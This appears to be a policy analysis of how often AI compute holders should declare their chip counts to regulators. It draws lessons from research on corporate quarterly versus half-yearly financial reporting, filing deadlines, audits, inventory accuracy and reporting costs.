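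The same paper cites two smaller studies that are relevant to chip counts. One looked at 34 companies on the American Stock Exchange that began reporting more than once a year in the 1960s. Their share prices then moved less around the annual results, because investors already had some of the news. Interim chip counts would similarly make the annual declaration less surprising.

Andrew Van Buskirk's study of US retailers that published monthly sales is less encouraging. It found no evidence that investors in companies with more frequent sales figures were more equally informed. A chip count is more like a monthly sales total than a full set of accounts, because both are single figures that give little information about why they changed. If a drafter has to choose between frequency and detail, a quarterly count that lists chip models and sites might therefore be better than a monthly total.

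### What companies publish when nobody makes them

Many companies keep reporting quarterly when they don't have to. From 1951 to 1954, when the SEC required full accounts only once a year, 69% of the companies in Fu and colleagues' sample reported quarterly. From 1955 to 1969, when the requirement was half-yearly, the share was 87%. Most UK companies made a similar choice after 2014.

The New York Stock Exchange spent decades before 1970 pushing companies to report, so the reports they published in those years aren't good evidence that investors' demands are enough and that regulators needn't do much. Butler and colleagues write that when the exchange asked a railroad company for its accounts in 1866, the treasurer replied that the company published none. In 1923 the exchange began to require quarterly reports from newly listed companies, and in 1926 it asked all the others to commit to them.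 A quarter of its listed companies had agreed to report quarterly in 1926, and 63% did so by the end of 1931.

Other US exchanges opposed interim reporting because they feared that overly burdensome rules would drive companies to have their shares traded elsewhere. The American Stock Exchange did not require quarterly reports from newly listed companies until 1962, and some companies already listed there ignored its request to report quarterly too.

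Few organizations have that kind of hold over a compute holder:

- **Customers** who rent computing time mainly want to know whether there is enough of it for them.
- **Lenders** that accept chips as security for a loan need an accurate count, but they can ask for it privately.
- **Shareholders** in a listed holder may want to know about its chips, but they care more about the money the chips bring in, and many holders aren't listed.
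- **Chip makers** come closest to the New York Stock Exchange, since they could refuse to sell to anyone who doesn't publish a count. But they would risk losing customers to a competitor that didn't ask for one, just as the smaller exchanges feared losing companies.

Governments that control chip exports could ask for declarations before they approve a sale, but those declarations would not be voluntary. Countries that compete to attract data centers may ask for less. For these reasons, the high rate of voluntary reporting among listed companies is weak evidence that compute holders would keep declaring every quarter if a regulator required only half-yearly counts.

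Companies that keep reporting may also publish less each time. The Vienna Stock Exchange relaxed its quarterly reporting requirement in several steps for companies in its main market segment. Few of them stopped their quarterly reports, but most shortened them, mainly by leaving out the notes to the accounts. Bornemann and colleagues, who studied the companies' responses, summarize these results in the European Accounting Association's *How often and how much information should publicly listed firms report?*.

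The notes explain how a company calculated its figures and break some of them down, so readers still got the totals but had less to check them against. A compute holder might similarly keep publishing its total but drop the list of chip models and sites. A regulator that counted how many holders still reported would see little change, even though inspectors had lost the details they need most. If a regulator wants to rely on voluntary declarations between compulsory ones, it should at least publish a standard form for them.

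The Council of Institutional Investors (2026), which represents US pension funds and other large investors, told the SEC that researchers had noted unwelcome earnings surprises, more volatile share prices and less analyst coverage in the UK and the EU. The council opposes half-yearly reporting and gave no figures for these effects. But losing analyst coverage would matter, because investors would turn to analysts, among other sources, when companies report less.

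### What the formal report adds

Companies that stopped filing Form 10-Q could still publish earnings releases, so the loss to readers depends on what the form adds to them. Li and Ramesh (2009) measured how share prices responded to more than 240,000 annual and quarterly filings from 1996 to 2006. When a Form 10-Q came after the earnings release, as about 80% of them did, prices hardly reacted to it. Supporters of half-yearly reporting can therefore argue that investors would lose little if companies dropped the form but kept the release.

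A share price reacts on the day to whatever is new in a document, so it doesn't show how useful the document is to someone comparing five companies a year later, or to a lender checking whether a borrower has kept to the terms of a loan. In a 2026 CFA Institute survey cited by the Council of Institutional Investors, 69% of respondents said the additional information in a Form 10-Q had affected their view of a company. The survey also found that 57% expected quarterly earnings releases to contain less information if companies reported half-yearly.

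An earnings release also lacks most of what makes the form reliable. According to the Council of Institutional Investors, a Form 10-Q differs in four ways:

- An outside accountant has reviewed the figures.
- The chief executive and finance chief have certified the report.
- Managers face greater legal liability if it is misleading.
- The figures carry standard tags that let software read and compare them.

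The weak price reaction probably doesn't carry over to compute. Most holders don't publish a chip count before they declare it to a regulator, so the declaration would usually be the first news of it. That could change if holders also sent notices of large deliveries, but the regulator would still need the count to check that the notices were complete.

The four differences matter for chips too. A holder might tell journalists that it has "over 100,000" chips without saying whether this includes chips it rents, has on order or hasn't unpacked. A regulator can't add up figures like that or compare them with last year's. If it accepts informal updates between formal declarations, it should treat them as a reason to ask questions, but leave them out of its totals.

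### Could satellite images or power data fill the gap?

Outsiders can estimate a holder's chips without its help. Satellite images show new buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substations, often months before the chips are installed. That is earlier than a chip count, which only includes chips that have already arrived. But once the building is finished, a holder can replace old chips with much more powerful ones without changing how the building looks from above.

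An analyst can learn more about what is inside a site from its electricity use. If a site draws 100 megawatts and each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, about 71,000 chips are running. If each chip uses 2 kilowatts, the number is 50,000. An analyst who assumes the wrong chip model could be off by about 21,000 chips. Chips in storage use no power, and a site that draws less power than last month may have lost chips or just had less work for them to do.

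Power data are better for checking a declaration than for replacing one. If a holder declares 50,000 chips of a known model and the site draws far more power than those chips need, inspectors know to investigate that site. Without a recent declaration, they have to guess the model and the workload, and the guess gets less reliable as the holder buys and sells chips. Longer gaps between declarations would make inspectors rely more on power data even as the data became less useful.

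These sources also wouldn't be available to everyone. A national regulator may be able to get electricity records from the local power company, but a foreign government usually can't, and states without good satellites would have to buy images. If declarations became less frequent, governments with poor estimates might guess from what other holders had declared, much as investors in companies that report half-yearly do with US companies' results. A treaty body could reduce this difference between governments by buying commercial satellite images and sending every member the same estimates, with a range for each site.

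## Whether more frequent reports contain more errors

A compute holder that reports four times a year has twice as many chances to make a mistake as one that reports twice. A regulator that moves from half-yearly to quarterly reports should therefore expect more corrections, even if holders are as careful as before.

But more mistakes don't necessarily leave readers misinformed for longer. Suppose one count in twenty is wrong on either schedule, and the next count corrects it. Over ten years, a half-yearly reporter makes about one mistake, which lasts six months, and a quarterly reporter makes about two, which last three months each. Readers have a wrong figure for about six months in both cases.

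Frequent reporting therefore makes readers worse off mainly if each report becomes less accurate. This might happen with company accounts for three reasons: a quarter is a short period over which to measure earnings, companies have little time to prepare the report, and accountants check interim figures less thoroughly than annual ones. Only the first results from the reporting interval, because the deadline and the level of checking are chosen separately.

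### Why a quarter's earnings need more guesswork

Interim reports use more estimates than annual ones, and some of those estimates depend on what managers expect for the rest of the year. *Benefits and Costs of Auditor's Assurance* (Bédard and Courteau, 2013) notes that companies may have to correct these estimates in later quarters.

A company's tax rate, for example, depends on its profit for the whole year, so in each quarterly report managers forecast the yearly rate and apply it to the profit so far. Suppose a company earns $100 million before tax in every quarter and expects a rate of 25%. It records $25 million of tax in each of the first three quarters. At the end of the year, it finds that it owes 22%, or $88 million. It has already recorded $75 million, so it records only $13 million in the fourth quarter.

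The company's annual profit after tax, $312 million, is correct, but all four quarterly figures are wrong. With the right tax rate, each quarter would have shown $78 million, but the first three showed $75 million and the last showed $87 million, which is 11.5% too high. The year's correction distorts the last period less when that period is longer. If the company had reported half-yearly, its second-half profit would have been $162 million instead of $156 million, or 3.8% too high.

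Companies treat other costs in a similar way. For example, they may set aside part of the annual staff bonus each quarter before they know how large the full bonus will be. Accountants call this the integral method because it treats each quarter as part of a year. Comprix, Mills and Schmidt point out in *Earnings Management to Meet or Beat Analyst Earnings Forecasts* that the method gives managers discretion over how much cost to record and when.

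The same three researchers found in *Bias in Quarterly Estimates of Annual Effective Tax Rates and Earnings Management* that companies' estimates in the first three quarters were systematically higher than the final rate. If managers were simply bad at forecasting, their estimates would be too low about as often as too high. Companies were also more likely to reverse an earlier increase in the estimated rate when they would otherwise have missed analysts' earnings forecasts. Managers can use tax to meet those forecasts because it is one of the last accounts that companies close before they announce their results, as *Last-Chance Earnings Management* (Dhaliwal, Gleason and Mills, 2004) explains.

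Reports can also contain honest mistakes. The conference paper *Determinants and Consequences of Intra-year Error in Annual Effective Tax Rate Estimates* traces errors in companies' tax estimates both to the difficulty of predicting some businesses and to managers' incentives. Investors gave less weight to the earnings of companies whose estimates were further off.

Similar corrections appear elsewhere in fourth-quarter accounts. Binz finds in *The Fourth Quarter Earnings Effect* that companies bring in more cash from operations in the fourth quarter than in the other three, but that the estimated items in their accounts lower earnings. Binz attributes this largely to managers' estimates of expenses rather than to real changes in the business.

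Companies also find ordinary errors when they close the year. In the fourth quarter of 2018, the hotel company Marriott found mistakes in its accounting for its loyalty program. Correcting them added $99 million to its net income for the first three quarters combined, according to its *Financial Information*. Marriott considered the errors immaterial to the earlier accounts but still revised the quarterly figures.

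Very little of this applies to chip counts. A count for 31 March doesn't depend on how many chips the holder will own in December, and it is no harder to make three months after the last count than six. Other items a regulator might ask for are more like earnings. Planned capacity is a forecast, and a holder may have to estimate its electricity use for March if the power company hasn't sent the bill yet. A drafter could ask for a chip count every quarter and leave the estimates for the annual declaration.

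### What happened when the SEC shortened its deadlines

US companies used to have 90 days after year-end to file an annual report and 45 days after quarter-end to file a quarterly one. The SEC shortened both deadlines in steps for all but the smallest companies. For financial years ending on or after 15 December 2003, these companies had 75 days to file the annual report and 40 days to file each quarterly report after that. The SEC planned to cut the deadlines to 60 and 35 days a year later but postponed the change. It eventually applied the 60-day deadline only to the largest companies and never introduced the 35-day one.

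Companies had warned that faster reports would be less accurate. The American Society of Corporate Secretaries surveyed its members about the plan to shorten deadlines, and 220 companies responded. About two-thirds expected their figures to become less precise, and about half expected to catch fewer errors. These companies had an interest in keeping the longer deadlines, but later research partly supports their warning.

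Boland, Bronson and Hogan (2015), in *Accelerated Filing Deadlines, Internal Controls, and Financial Statement Quality*, looked for misstatements that first arose just after each deadline change, when errors caused by the new deadline would most likely appear. Lambert, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Audit time pressure and earnings quality*, measured the quality of companies' reported earnings. Doyle and Magilke (2013), in *Decision Usefulness and Accelerated Filing Deadlines*, measured how strongly share prices responded to the annual report, a sign of how useful investors found it.

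| | Smaller companies, 90 to 75 days | Large companies, 90 to 75 days | Large companies, 75 to 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| New misstatements (Boland and colleagues) | More likely | No similar increase | No similar increase |
| Earnings quality where the audit got shorter (Lambert and colleagues) | Fell most | Fell less | Fell less than after the first cut |
| Share price response to the annual report (Doyle and Magilke) | Weaker | No significant change | Stronger |

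All three teams found more harm at smaller companies. The share price results suggest that less reliable figures hurt investors in those companies more than getting the figures 15 days sooner helped them. Investors in the largest companies seem to have benefited when the deadline fell to 60 days.

Lambert and colleagues found lower earnings quality only where the new deadline reduced the number of days between the end of the year and the audit report. Companies that already finished early did not have to speed up. *An examination of the association between interim audits and final audits* (Lin and Yen, 2023) cites another study, by Bryant-Kutcher and colleagues, that found a higher risk of restatements when the shorter deadlines put auditors under significant time pressure.

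Before setting a deadline, a compute regulator could therefore ask holders how long a count takes them. If the regulator shortened the deadline from 45 days to 20, a holder that can produce its total in ten days would lose nothing, but a smaller holder that waits for spreadsheets from several landlords might have to guess. The regulator could give small holders longer, and the national total would be almost as current, because their chips make up a small part of it.

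The damage to accuracy was temporary. Boland and colleagues found that the smaller companies became less likely to make new misstatements after the US introduced stricter requirements for internal controls, the procedures companies use to prevent and catch errors in their accounts. It's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from those requirements and how much from practice with the new deadline.

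The accounts also contain difficult items that a chip count doesn't. Lambert and colleagues surveyed 32 retired audit partners, who said that time pressure made it harder to obtain and assess complex valuations, such as those for pensions and goodwill (what a company paid for another business beyond the value of that business's separate assets). The partners said it also made corrections harder to settle with the company. Holders don't need to value their chips to count them, so a short deadline should do less harm to the accuracy of a chip count, at least where their records are in order.

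### Late reports and overstretched auditors

Companies that take longer to report can have worse accounts, despite what these findings might suggest. Audit Analytics' *Are Lengthy Audit Report Lags a Warning Signal?* describes a study in which companies with longer audits were more likely to restate their accounts later. Messy records probably cause both the delay and the errors. A regulator should therefore investigate when a holder that usually reports in 15 days suddenly needs 44.

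Impink and colleagues found that shorter deadlines didn't make US companies file late more often (*Did accelerated filing requirements and SOX section 404 affect the timeliness of 10-K filings?*, 2012). But about half of the companies with serious weaknesses in their internal controls did file late. When companies announced a delay without a meaningful explanation, their share prices fell by 1.44%. Compute holders won't face that reaction from investors, so the regulator has to ask them to explain delays.

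A shorter deadline can slow audits at companies it doesn't apply to. The SEC's changes left out the smallest companies, but many of them used the same auditors as the larger ones. *Unexpected Consequences* reports that the new rules strained auditors' resources, and that small companies' audits took longer when their auditor had many clients with the shorter deadline. New internal control rules also added work to the larger companies' audits, so the deadline wasn't the only cause.

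Compute inspectors could face the same problem. If every large holder has to report as of 31 March and be ready for inspection by 20 April, inspectors will have little time for smaller holders that month. They could keep the common counting date, which prevents double counting, but spread their visits over the quarter. For later visits, they would need the holder's records of chips that arrived or left since 31 March.

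A tight deadline may reduce the detail in event notices. Jessica Watkins studied what happened when the SEC shortened the deadline for Form 8-K, the US event notice. Companies that were likely to struggle with the new deadline provided less detail, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Watkins paper accepted by TAR*. On the day these companies filed, investors disagreed more and the information gap between them grew.

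A regulator could ask a holder to report a large chip delivery within a few days, giving only the site, the date and the number of chips. The holder could then provide serial numbers with its next periodic count, when it has had time to unpack and record everything.

### How much a light check achieves

Bédard and Courteau note that accountants reviewing an interim report don't normally inspect physical assets, ask outsiders to confirm the figures or examine documents, unless something they hear seems implausible. A chip inspector would rely mostly on those steps.

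Canada is a good place to study whether reviews help, because companies there can choose whether to have them. Bédard and Courteau compared listed companies in 2004 and 2005, adjusting for the possibility that companies that pay for reviews differ from the rest. They looked for signs that managers had manipulated earnings, including unusual estimates and results that reversed direction in the fourth quarter. Reviewed companies showed no fewer of these signs than the others, either in the first three quarters or in the fourth.

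This doesn't prove that reviews are useless. Bédard and Courteau acknowledge that their methods may have been unable to detect a benefit. Canadian companies also had other safeguards by then, such as managers' certification of interim reports, which may have left less for reviews to improve. Two earlier US studies they cite found better reporting when accountants reviewed each quarter's figures at the time instead of at the end of the year.

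Auditors can also do more of the annual audit before the year ends. Christensen, Newton and Wilkins (2020), in *Archival Evidence on the Audit Process*, studied this using private data from a global accounting firm. Clients whose auditors did more work early were less likely to file late or to have serious control weaknesses, but on average they were no less likely to misstate their accounts. Audit quality did improve when senior staff were heavily involved in the early work.

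A full audit of the half-yearly report may help more. Lin and Yen studied Chinese listed companies from 2007 to 2016. About 6% had their half-yearly reports audited, and these companies received their annual audit reports about five days sooner than the others and were less likely to restate their annual accounts.

But only about 1,170 of the 19,206 observations, each covering one company in one year, involved an audited half-yearly report. At the sample's average rate of 3.5%, that group would have had only about 41 restatements. Well-run companies may also have been more willing to pay for an extra audit, although Lin and Yen's results held when they tried to account for this.

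These studies suggest that a regulator gains more from a few thorough checks than from a light check of every report. For chips, a thorough check can still be small. Suppose a holder lists 100,000 chips by serial number, and 2% of them aren't at their listed locations. An inspector who picks 100 serial numbers at random and looks for the chips has an 87% chance of finding at least one missing. With 30 serial numbers, the chance falls to 45%.

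Checking the list this way can't reveal chips that the holder never put on it. To find those, inspectors have to choose chips in the racks and storerooms and look for their serial numbers on the list. Even that fails if the holder keeps the chips at an undeclared site, which inspectors would have to find with satellite images, power data or sales records.

### Publishing before the checks are finished

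Companies often announce their annual results before their auditors have finished. This became more common in the US after new auditing standards made annual audits take longer, because many companies kept their usual announcement dates. Bronson, Hogan and colleagues (2011) found that companies were more likely to revise results they had released before the audit was complete. They estimated that companies would have made 35% fewer revisions in 2005 if they had waited for the audit as often as they used to.

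Auditors may also hesitate to correct a figure that is already public. *An Investigation of Auditors' Judgments When Companies Release Earnings Before Audit Completion* describes an experiment in which audit partners and senior managers were less likely to recommend corrections when the company had already announced its earnings. The effect disappeared when the company's audit committee, the board members who oversee its accounts, was actively involved and kept in touch with the auditors.

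Inspectors could feel similar pressure if they find a mistake after a government has announced its national chip total. A treaty body could reduce that pressure by labeling every total provisional until inspections are complete and publishing revisions on a fixed date. Governments would then expect some revisions and find them less embarrassing.

### A simple figure, reported every month

Listed companies in Taiwan must publish one simple figure, their monthly revenue, by the tenth day of the following month. Large US companies have 40 days after the end of a quarter to file their quarterly report.

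Revenue is easier to report than earnings because managers don't have to forecast a tax rate or the annual bonus. They still have to decide, for example, whether goods shipped on the last day of the month count as sold. A chip count requires similar decisions about chips in transit.

The Taiwanese system suggests that many companies can deliver a single figure within ten days, but that figure may be wrong. Researchers could check it by adding up a company's three monthly totals for a quarter and comparing the sum with the revenue in its quarterly accounts, which go through a more thorough process. In earlier research on Taiwan, Lin and Yen found that investors gave more weight to audited interim reports than to those accountants had only reviewed.

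Compute holders could follow the same pattern, with an unchecked monthly total and a more detailed quarterly declaration. If a holder's monthly totals often differed from its quarterly ones, the regulator would know to look at its records. This comparison would miss errors in records that the holder used for both reports, because the totals would still agree.

### Records drift until somebody counts

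Most holders will probably take their declared totals from an inventory database instead of counting every chip, so the totals will be only as accurate as the database. DeHoratius and Raman (2008), in *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, compared nearly 370,000 stock records from 37 stores of one retailer with the actual stock and found that about 65% were wrong.

Data centers should have much more accurate inventory records than shops. Customers don't handle the hardware, and an expensive chip with a serial number is harder to lose than a cheap item on a shelf. Errors in individual records can also cancel out. If a database lists 50 chips at the wrong site, the counts for both sites are wrong but the holder's total is right.

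Even so, the records can go wrong in similar ways. Technicians may replace a failed unit without updating the database, or a delivery may contain fewer chips than the invoice lists. If such mistakes affect another 0.2% of records every month and nobody corrects them, a holder with 100,000 chips would have 600 wrong records after three months and 2,400 after a year.

More frequent reports don't reduce this error if they all come from the same database. A holder that reports every month but checks its racks once a year could have more than 2,000 wrong records by its eleventh report. One that reports twice a year and checks its racks before each report would never have more than about 1,200. A regulator should therefore ask when the holder last checked its records against the actual chips, and set a minimum frequency for these checks as well as for reports.

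Frequent reporting could still help indirectly, because staff who must produce a total every quarter have a reason to keep the database up to date. With six months between reports, they might put it off. How much this matters would depend on how the holder runs its sites.

Software can list the chips in running servers, so the holder doesn't need to send someone to every rack. It may miss chips in boxes or in servers that aren't connected, so staff still have to visit the storerooms.

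### Likely mistakes in a chip count

Several mistakes are easy to foresee, and a drafter can prevent many of them by deciding in advance how holders should treat each case:

| On the counting date | What could go wrong | A possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chips are in transit | The seller has already removed them from its records and the buyer hasn't added them yet | The seller declares them until the buyer signs for them |
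| Chips are spare or under repair | Staff count only the racks and leave out storerooms and repair shops | Holders declare every chip that works or can be repaired, wherever it is |
| One company leases chips from another | Both declare them, or each leaves it to the other | The operator declares them and names the owner |
| Chips are installed but have no power | Software lists only the chips in running servers | Holders declare them and state how many have power |
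| A site reports servers instead of chips | 1,500 servers with eight chips each appear as 1,500 chips | The form asks for both numbers and the chip model |

These mistakes differ greatly in size. The site that confuses servers with chips leaves out 10,500 chips. By comparison, if a holder receives 5,000 chips a month and each takes six days to arrive, about 1,000 are in transit on a typical day.

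More frequent counts won't fix either of these errors. If nobody declares chips in transit, each count will miss about 1,000 of them. Chips missed in March will appear in the June count, but by then others will be in transit. The site that reports servers as chips will repeat the mistake every quarter until someone notices.

Leasing is harder to settle with one rule, because more than two companies may be involved. A finance company might own the chips, a cloud provider might run them, and an AI developer might rent all of them for a year. If each company lists serial numbers, the regulator can find duplicates by matching the lists. If they report only totals, it can't tell 30,000 chips declared three times from 90,000 different chips.

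When the owner and the operator are in different countries, each country's regulator may lack one of the two lists. A treaty body could match the lists, but holders might not want to give serial numbers to an international organization. They could instead give the owner's name and the number of chips at each site, which would reveal less but still show where the declarations differ.

Holders will probably make most of these mistakes in their first few counts, while they are still learning the definitions. A quarterly schedule gives them four attempts in the first year instead of two, so problems with the form should show up sooner. Holders should restate their earlier counts, because chips they had left out would otherwise look like new purchases.

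## What each extra report costs

A company that files a quarterly report pays its staff to close the books and write the text, and pays lawyers, accountants and other outsiders to check and format it. The SEC estimated these costs in its 2026 proposal, in enough detail to give some idea of how they would change on other reporting schedules.

### The SEC's estimate

The SEC expects companies to file 19,419 Forms 10-Q each year. It divided its totals for staff hours and outside fees by that number to get 135.14 hours and $27,027 per form. It valued each hour at $616, a blend of rates for lawyers ($744), financial managers ($731), general managers ($666) and accountants ($348) that includes overheads.

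| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time for one Form 10-Q | 135.14 hours × $616 | $83,246 |
| One Form 10-Q | $83,246 + $27,027, rounded | $110,000 |
| Three Forms 10-Q | 3 × $110,000 | $330,000 |
| One Form 10-S | 162.18 hours × $616 + $32,432, rounded | $132,000 |
| Yearly saving for one company | $330,000 − $132,000 | $198,000 |
| Yearly saving for 1,195 companies | 1,195 × $198,000 | About $237 million |

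The 1,195 companies are 20% of the 5,976 that the proposal would affect. The SEC chose 20% after weighing companies' support for half-yearly reports in the Nasdaq survey against pressure from investors, analysts and lenders to keep quarterly ones. A different share would change the national total but not the $198,000.

The estimate of hours may be low. Companies in the Nasdaq survey said their employees spent an average of 853 hours a quarter on the reporting requirements, with a median of 300. They reported an average cost of $334,698 and a median of $75,000 (about $95,600 in 2025 prices). A few companies with very high costs, including one that spent $7 million a quarter, raise the average. Some companies may have left staff time out of these costs, since the question gave outside lawyers and vendors as its examples.

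The hourly rate matters too. If accountants did all of the internal work at $348 an hour, one Form 10-Q would cost about $74,000.

### How much of the cost is fixed

The SEC assumed that a Form 10-S would cost 1.2 times as much as a Form 10-Q. The 10-S covers six months instead of three, so staff have a longer period to review and may have more events to describe, but most of the work is the same for both forms.

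To see what this implies, suppose each report has a fixed cost, F, plus a cost, v, for every month it covers. If one Form 10-Q costs 1 unit, then:

- A three-month report costs F + 3v = 1.
- A six-month report costs F + 6v = 1.2.

Subtracting the first line from the second gives 3v = 0.2, so F is 0.8. About 80% of the cost of a quarterly report is therefore fixed. Over a year, a company pays the fixed cost once per report and the monthly cost 12 times, so the yearly cost of n reports is 0.8n + 0.8.

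The last column of the table shows how the result changes if a six-month report costs 1.5 times as much as a three-month one:

| Reports a year | Yearly cost if a six-month report costs 1.2 | Yearly cost if it costs 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10.4 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

These figures are extrapolations from the SEC's assumptions, not measurements. The SEC asked the public whether its 20% increase was reasonable. Moving from four reports to two cuts the yearly cost by 40% with the SEC's figure and by 25% with the higher figure.

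Under the formula, going from four reports to two saves 1.6 units, or $176,000, slightly less than the SEC's $198,000. The saving is smaller because the formula makes the second report of the year longer too, whereas the SEC left the cost of the annual report almost unchanged.

The formula also works only if every report has the same content. Under the formula, a single yearly report costs 1.6 units, but the SEC's paperwork estimates for the real annual report, Form 10-K, are about 1,695 hours and $334,000 in outside costs. With labor at $616 an hour, the total is nearly $1.4 million, or 12.5 times the cost of a Form 10-Q. By these estimates, one annual report costs more than twelve monthly reports the size of a Form 10-Q would. A regulator worried about costs should therefore consider the content of reports before their frequency.

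### What happened to audit fees

US companies report a single fee for reviews and the annual audit, so the SEC knew of no ready estimate of what the accountant's review adds to the cost of a Form 10-Q. It looked at evidence from Canada, where reviews are voluntary. Bédard and Courteau's study, which found no sign that reviews reduced earnings manipulation, also compared what companies paid their auditors.

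Bédard and Courteau's sample had 1,580 observations, 939 of which involved reviews. The reviewed companies paid four times as much in fees on average, but they also had about ten times the assets. After adjusting for size, complexity, legal risk and the decision to buy reviews, Bédard and Courteau found that fees were 18% higher with reviews.

Each of the three reviews costs about 6% of the annual audit fee on average. The SEC reasoned that a company that dropped two of them could save 12% of the fee, or less if the accountants had to do some of the same work later in the year. A company that pays $200,000 for its audit would save at most $24,000.

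Israel provides a more direct test because in 2017 it let small listed companies switch from quarterly to half-yearly reports. Keren Bar-Hava, an accounting professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, studied the change in 2021 and summarized her results in *How Shifting to Semi-Annual Financial Reporting Affects Market Dynamics and Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024). Companies that switched used 19.8% fewer hours of outside auditing and paid 16% less in fees, which works out to about 5% more per hour. Companies that kept reporting quarterly saw no significant change in fees.

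The sample included only 115 companies, 75 of which switched, according to Accounting Today's *The SEC wants companies to report less. Who will demand better accounting*. Those 75 chose to switch, so a company forced onto the same schedule might save less.

According to Globes' *Israeli researcher sucked into SEC legislative controversy*, both sides of the US debate now use the study. Supporters of half-yearly reporting cite the lower audit costs. Opponents cite other results, including a fall of about 2% in the share prices of companies that switched, measured from five days before to five days after. Shares in companies that kept quarterly reports rose by about 2.5%. Investors may have been reacting partly to what the choice suggested about a company's prospects, not just to the expectation of fewer reports.

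### Savings on paperwork and losses to shareholders

The SEC described several ways investors could lose from less frequent reports but did not estimate those losses in dollars. The Managed Funds Association, a trade group for hedge funds and similar firms, sent the agency a critique by Ron Alquist, who works for the association, and Craig Lewis, a Vanderbilt University professor acting as its consultant. The association's members use company reports to decide what to buy and sell, so they have an interest in frequent reporting.

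Alquist and Lewis (2026), in *Economic Analysis of the SEC’s Proposed Rule on Semiannual Reporting*, objected first to the assumption that 20% of companies would switch. Only about 9% of UK companies stopped quarterly reporting when they were allowed to in 2014. At that rate, the yearly saving would be about $106 million instead of $237 million. But UK interim statements could be a few paragraphs without accounts, so companies there had less to gain by stopping.

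Their larger objection was that less frequent reports could raise the cost of equity. Alquist and Lewis valued each company as the book value of its equity plus the profits analysts expected beyond the return shareholders require, discounted because they come later. They then raised the required return slightly and recalculated the values.

If the cost of equity rose by 0.05 percentage points, shareholders in the companies that switched would lose a total of $94.2 billion to $176.9 billion, depending on how the researchers estimated each company's starting cost of equity. The SEC's net savings are only $1.7 billion to $2.0 billion over ten years. If losses are proportional to the rise, an increase of about 0.001 percentage points would cancel the savings.

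Alquist and Lewis chose the 0.05 points as an illustration, not a prediction. They also assumed that the companies switching would make up 20% of the stock market's value. If mostly small companies switched, making up 2% of the market, the loss would be $9 billion to $18 billion. That is still several times the savings, so the result depends mainly on whether the cost of equity would rise at all. Fu and colleagues' historical evidence suggests that it might, but nobody could reliably measure a rise of 0.001 points.

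These dollar figures don't apply to compute, but a regulator could easily repeat the SEC's omission. If it counts only the hours holders spend on declarations, the least burdensome schedule will always be the one with the fewest reports. It also has to consider what inspectors would miss between counts, even if it can't estimate the dollar value of that loss.

Alquist and Lewis would rather shorten company reports than make them less frequent. Shorter reports would reduce paperwork without making investors wait longer for information. This is another reason to keep the quarterly chip count short and leave longer descriptions for the annual declaration.

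### Why some companies save less than others

Many loan agreements require companies to send the lender quarterly or even monthly figures. A company with such a loan still has to close its books every quarter, whatever the SEC requires, and may still pay an accountant to review the results. Reporting semiannually saves it only the cost of turning those figures into a public report.

Suppose producing the figures accounts for 60% of the cost of a Form 10-Q, or $66,000. A company that drops two of the forms but still produces the figures for its lender saves $44,000 on each. It spends $22,000 more on the longer half-yearly form, so its net saving is $66,000, a third of the SEC's estimate.

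Israel considered lenders' needs when it wrote its rule. Small companies with publicly held bonds couldn't use the half-yearly option, according to Barnea Jaffa Lande's *A New Amendment Eliminates the Need for Small Companies to Report Quarterly*.

Switching also has costs. Companies may have to change their internal procedures and renegotiate loans or executive pay that depend on quarterly results. The SEC acknowledged these costs but left them out of the $198,000.

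Fixed costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If a company with $10 million in yearly revenue spent the average $330,000 on its quarterly reports, it would use 3.3% of its revenue. A company with $10 billion in revenue could spend ten times as much and use only 0.033%. Small companies probably spend less than the average, but they can't cut the cost in proportion to their size.

The accountant's review may not burden small companies proportionally more than large ones. Before US reviews became compulsory, two large accounting firms expected them to add 5% to the audit fees of large clients and 15% or 20% to those of small ones. But Bédard and Courteau found no evidence in the Canadian data that fees rose by a greater percentage for smaller companies. The extra burden on small companies may therefore come more from staff time, legal advice and formatting.

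### Which costs would recur for chips

Compute holders need records of their chips anyway, much as companies need quarterly figures anyway if their lenders want them. Technicians need to know which chips are running and which have failed. Accountants need a list of equipment to calculate depreciation, which spreads the purchase price over the years of use. Insurers need to know what is at each site and what it would cost to replace.

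None of these records is enough for a chip declaration on its own. The accountants' list may record a whole delivery as one item, and an insurance schedule may give only the total value of a site. For the first declaration, the holder has to combine these records into one list and resolve the discrepancies. Later declarations can start from that list.

The next table takes the kinds of cost that companies described to the SEC and applies them to a chip count. It is based on reasoning about the tasks, not on costs measured at data centers.

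| Cost of a company report | First chip declaration | Each later declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the books | Combine purchase, site and repair records | Add chips that arrived and remove those that left |
| Outside advice | Work out how the definitions apply to leased and spare chips | Little, unless the rules or the business change |
| Lawyers | Check whether contracts with customers and landlords allow disclosure | Check the declaration before someone signs it |
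| Accountant's review | Prepare records for the first inspection | Depends on how many declarations inspectors check |
| Data tagging | Set up an export to the regulator's form | Very little |
| Managers' time | Decide who is responsible | Read and sign the declaration |

Separating setup time from the time spent on each declaration matters when a regulator compares schedules. Suppose a holder spends 2,000 hours setting up its records and 60 hours on each declaration. In the first year, it would spend 2,120 hours reporting half-yearly or 2,240 reporting quarterly, a difference of less than 6%. From the second year on, quarterly reporting would take twice as long, 240 hours instead of 120. At the SEC's hourly rate, the extra 120 hours would cost about $74,000 a year.

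Half-yearly accounts take longer to prepare than quarterly ones, but half-yearly chip counts might not, because each count refers to a single day. Nearly all of the recurring cost would then be fixed per report, so four counts would cost about twice as much as two. If the regulator also wants a list of deliveries and disposals, the holder has to record each one once, however often it reports.

Even if a chip declaration cost as much as a Form 10-Q, large holders could easily afford it. Four a year would cost $440,000. Assuming chips cost $30,000 each, that is 0.015% of what a holder with 100,000 chips paid for them, and about 1.5% for a holder with 1,000. The higher relative cost for small holders is a better reason to exempt them than to let large holders report less often.

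Legal review could become one of the largest recurring costs. If a false declaration can lead to a fine or a criminal charge, the person who signs it will want a lawyer to check it each time. Two lawyers working eight hours each would cost about $12,000 at the SEC's rate. A regulator could reduce this cost by letting holders correct honest mistakes within a fixed period without a penalty.

To protect secrets, the holder and the regulator need a secure way to send and store declarations, which they can build once. But someone has to check each declaration for details that could help a rival or a thief, and every new copy could leak.

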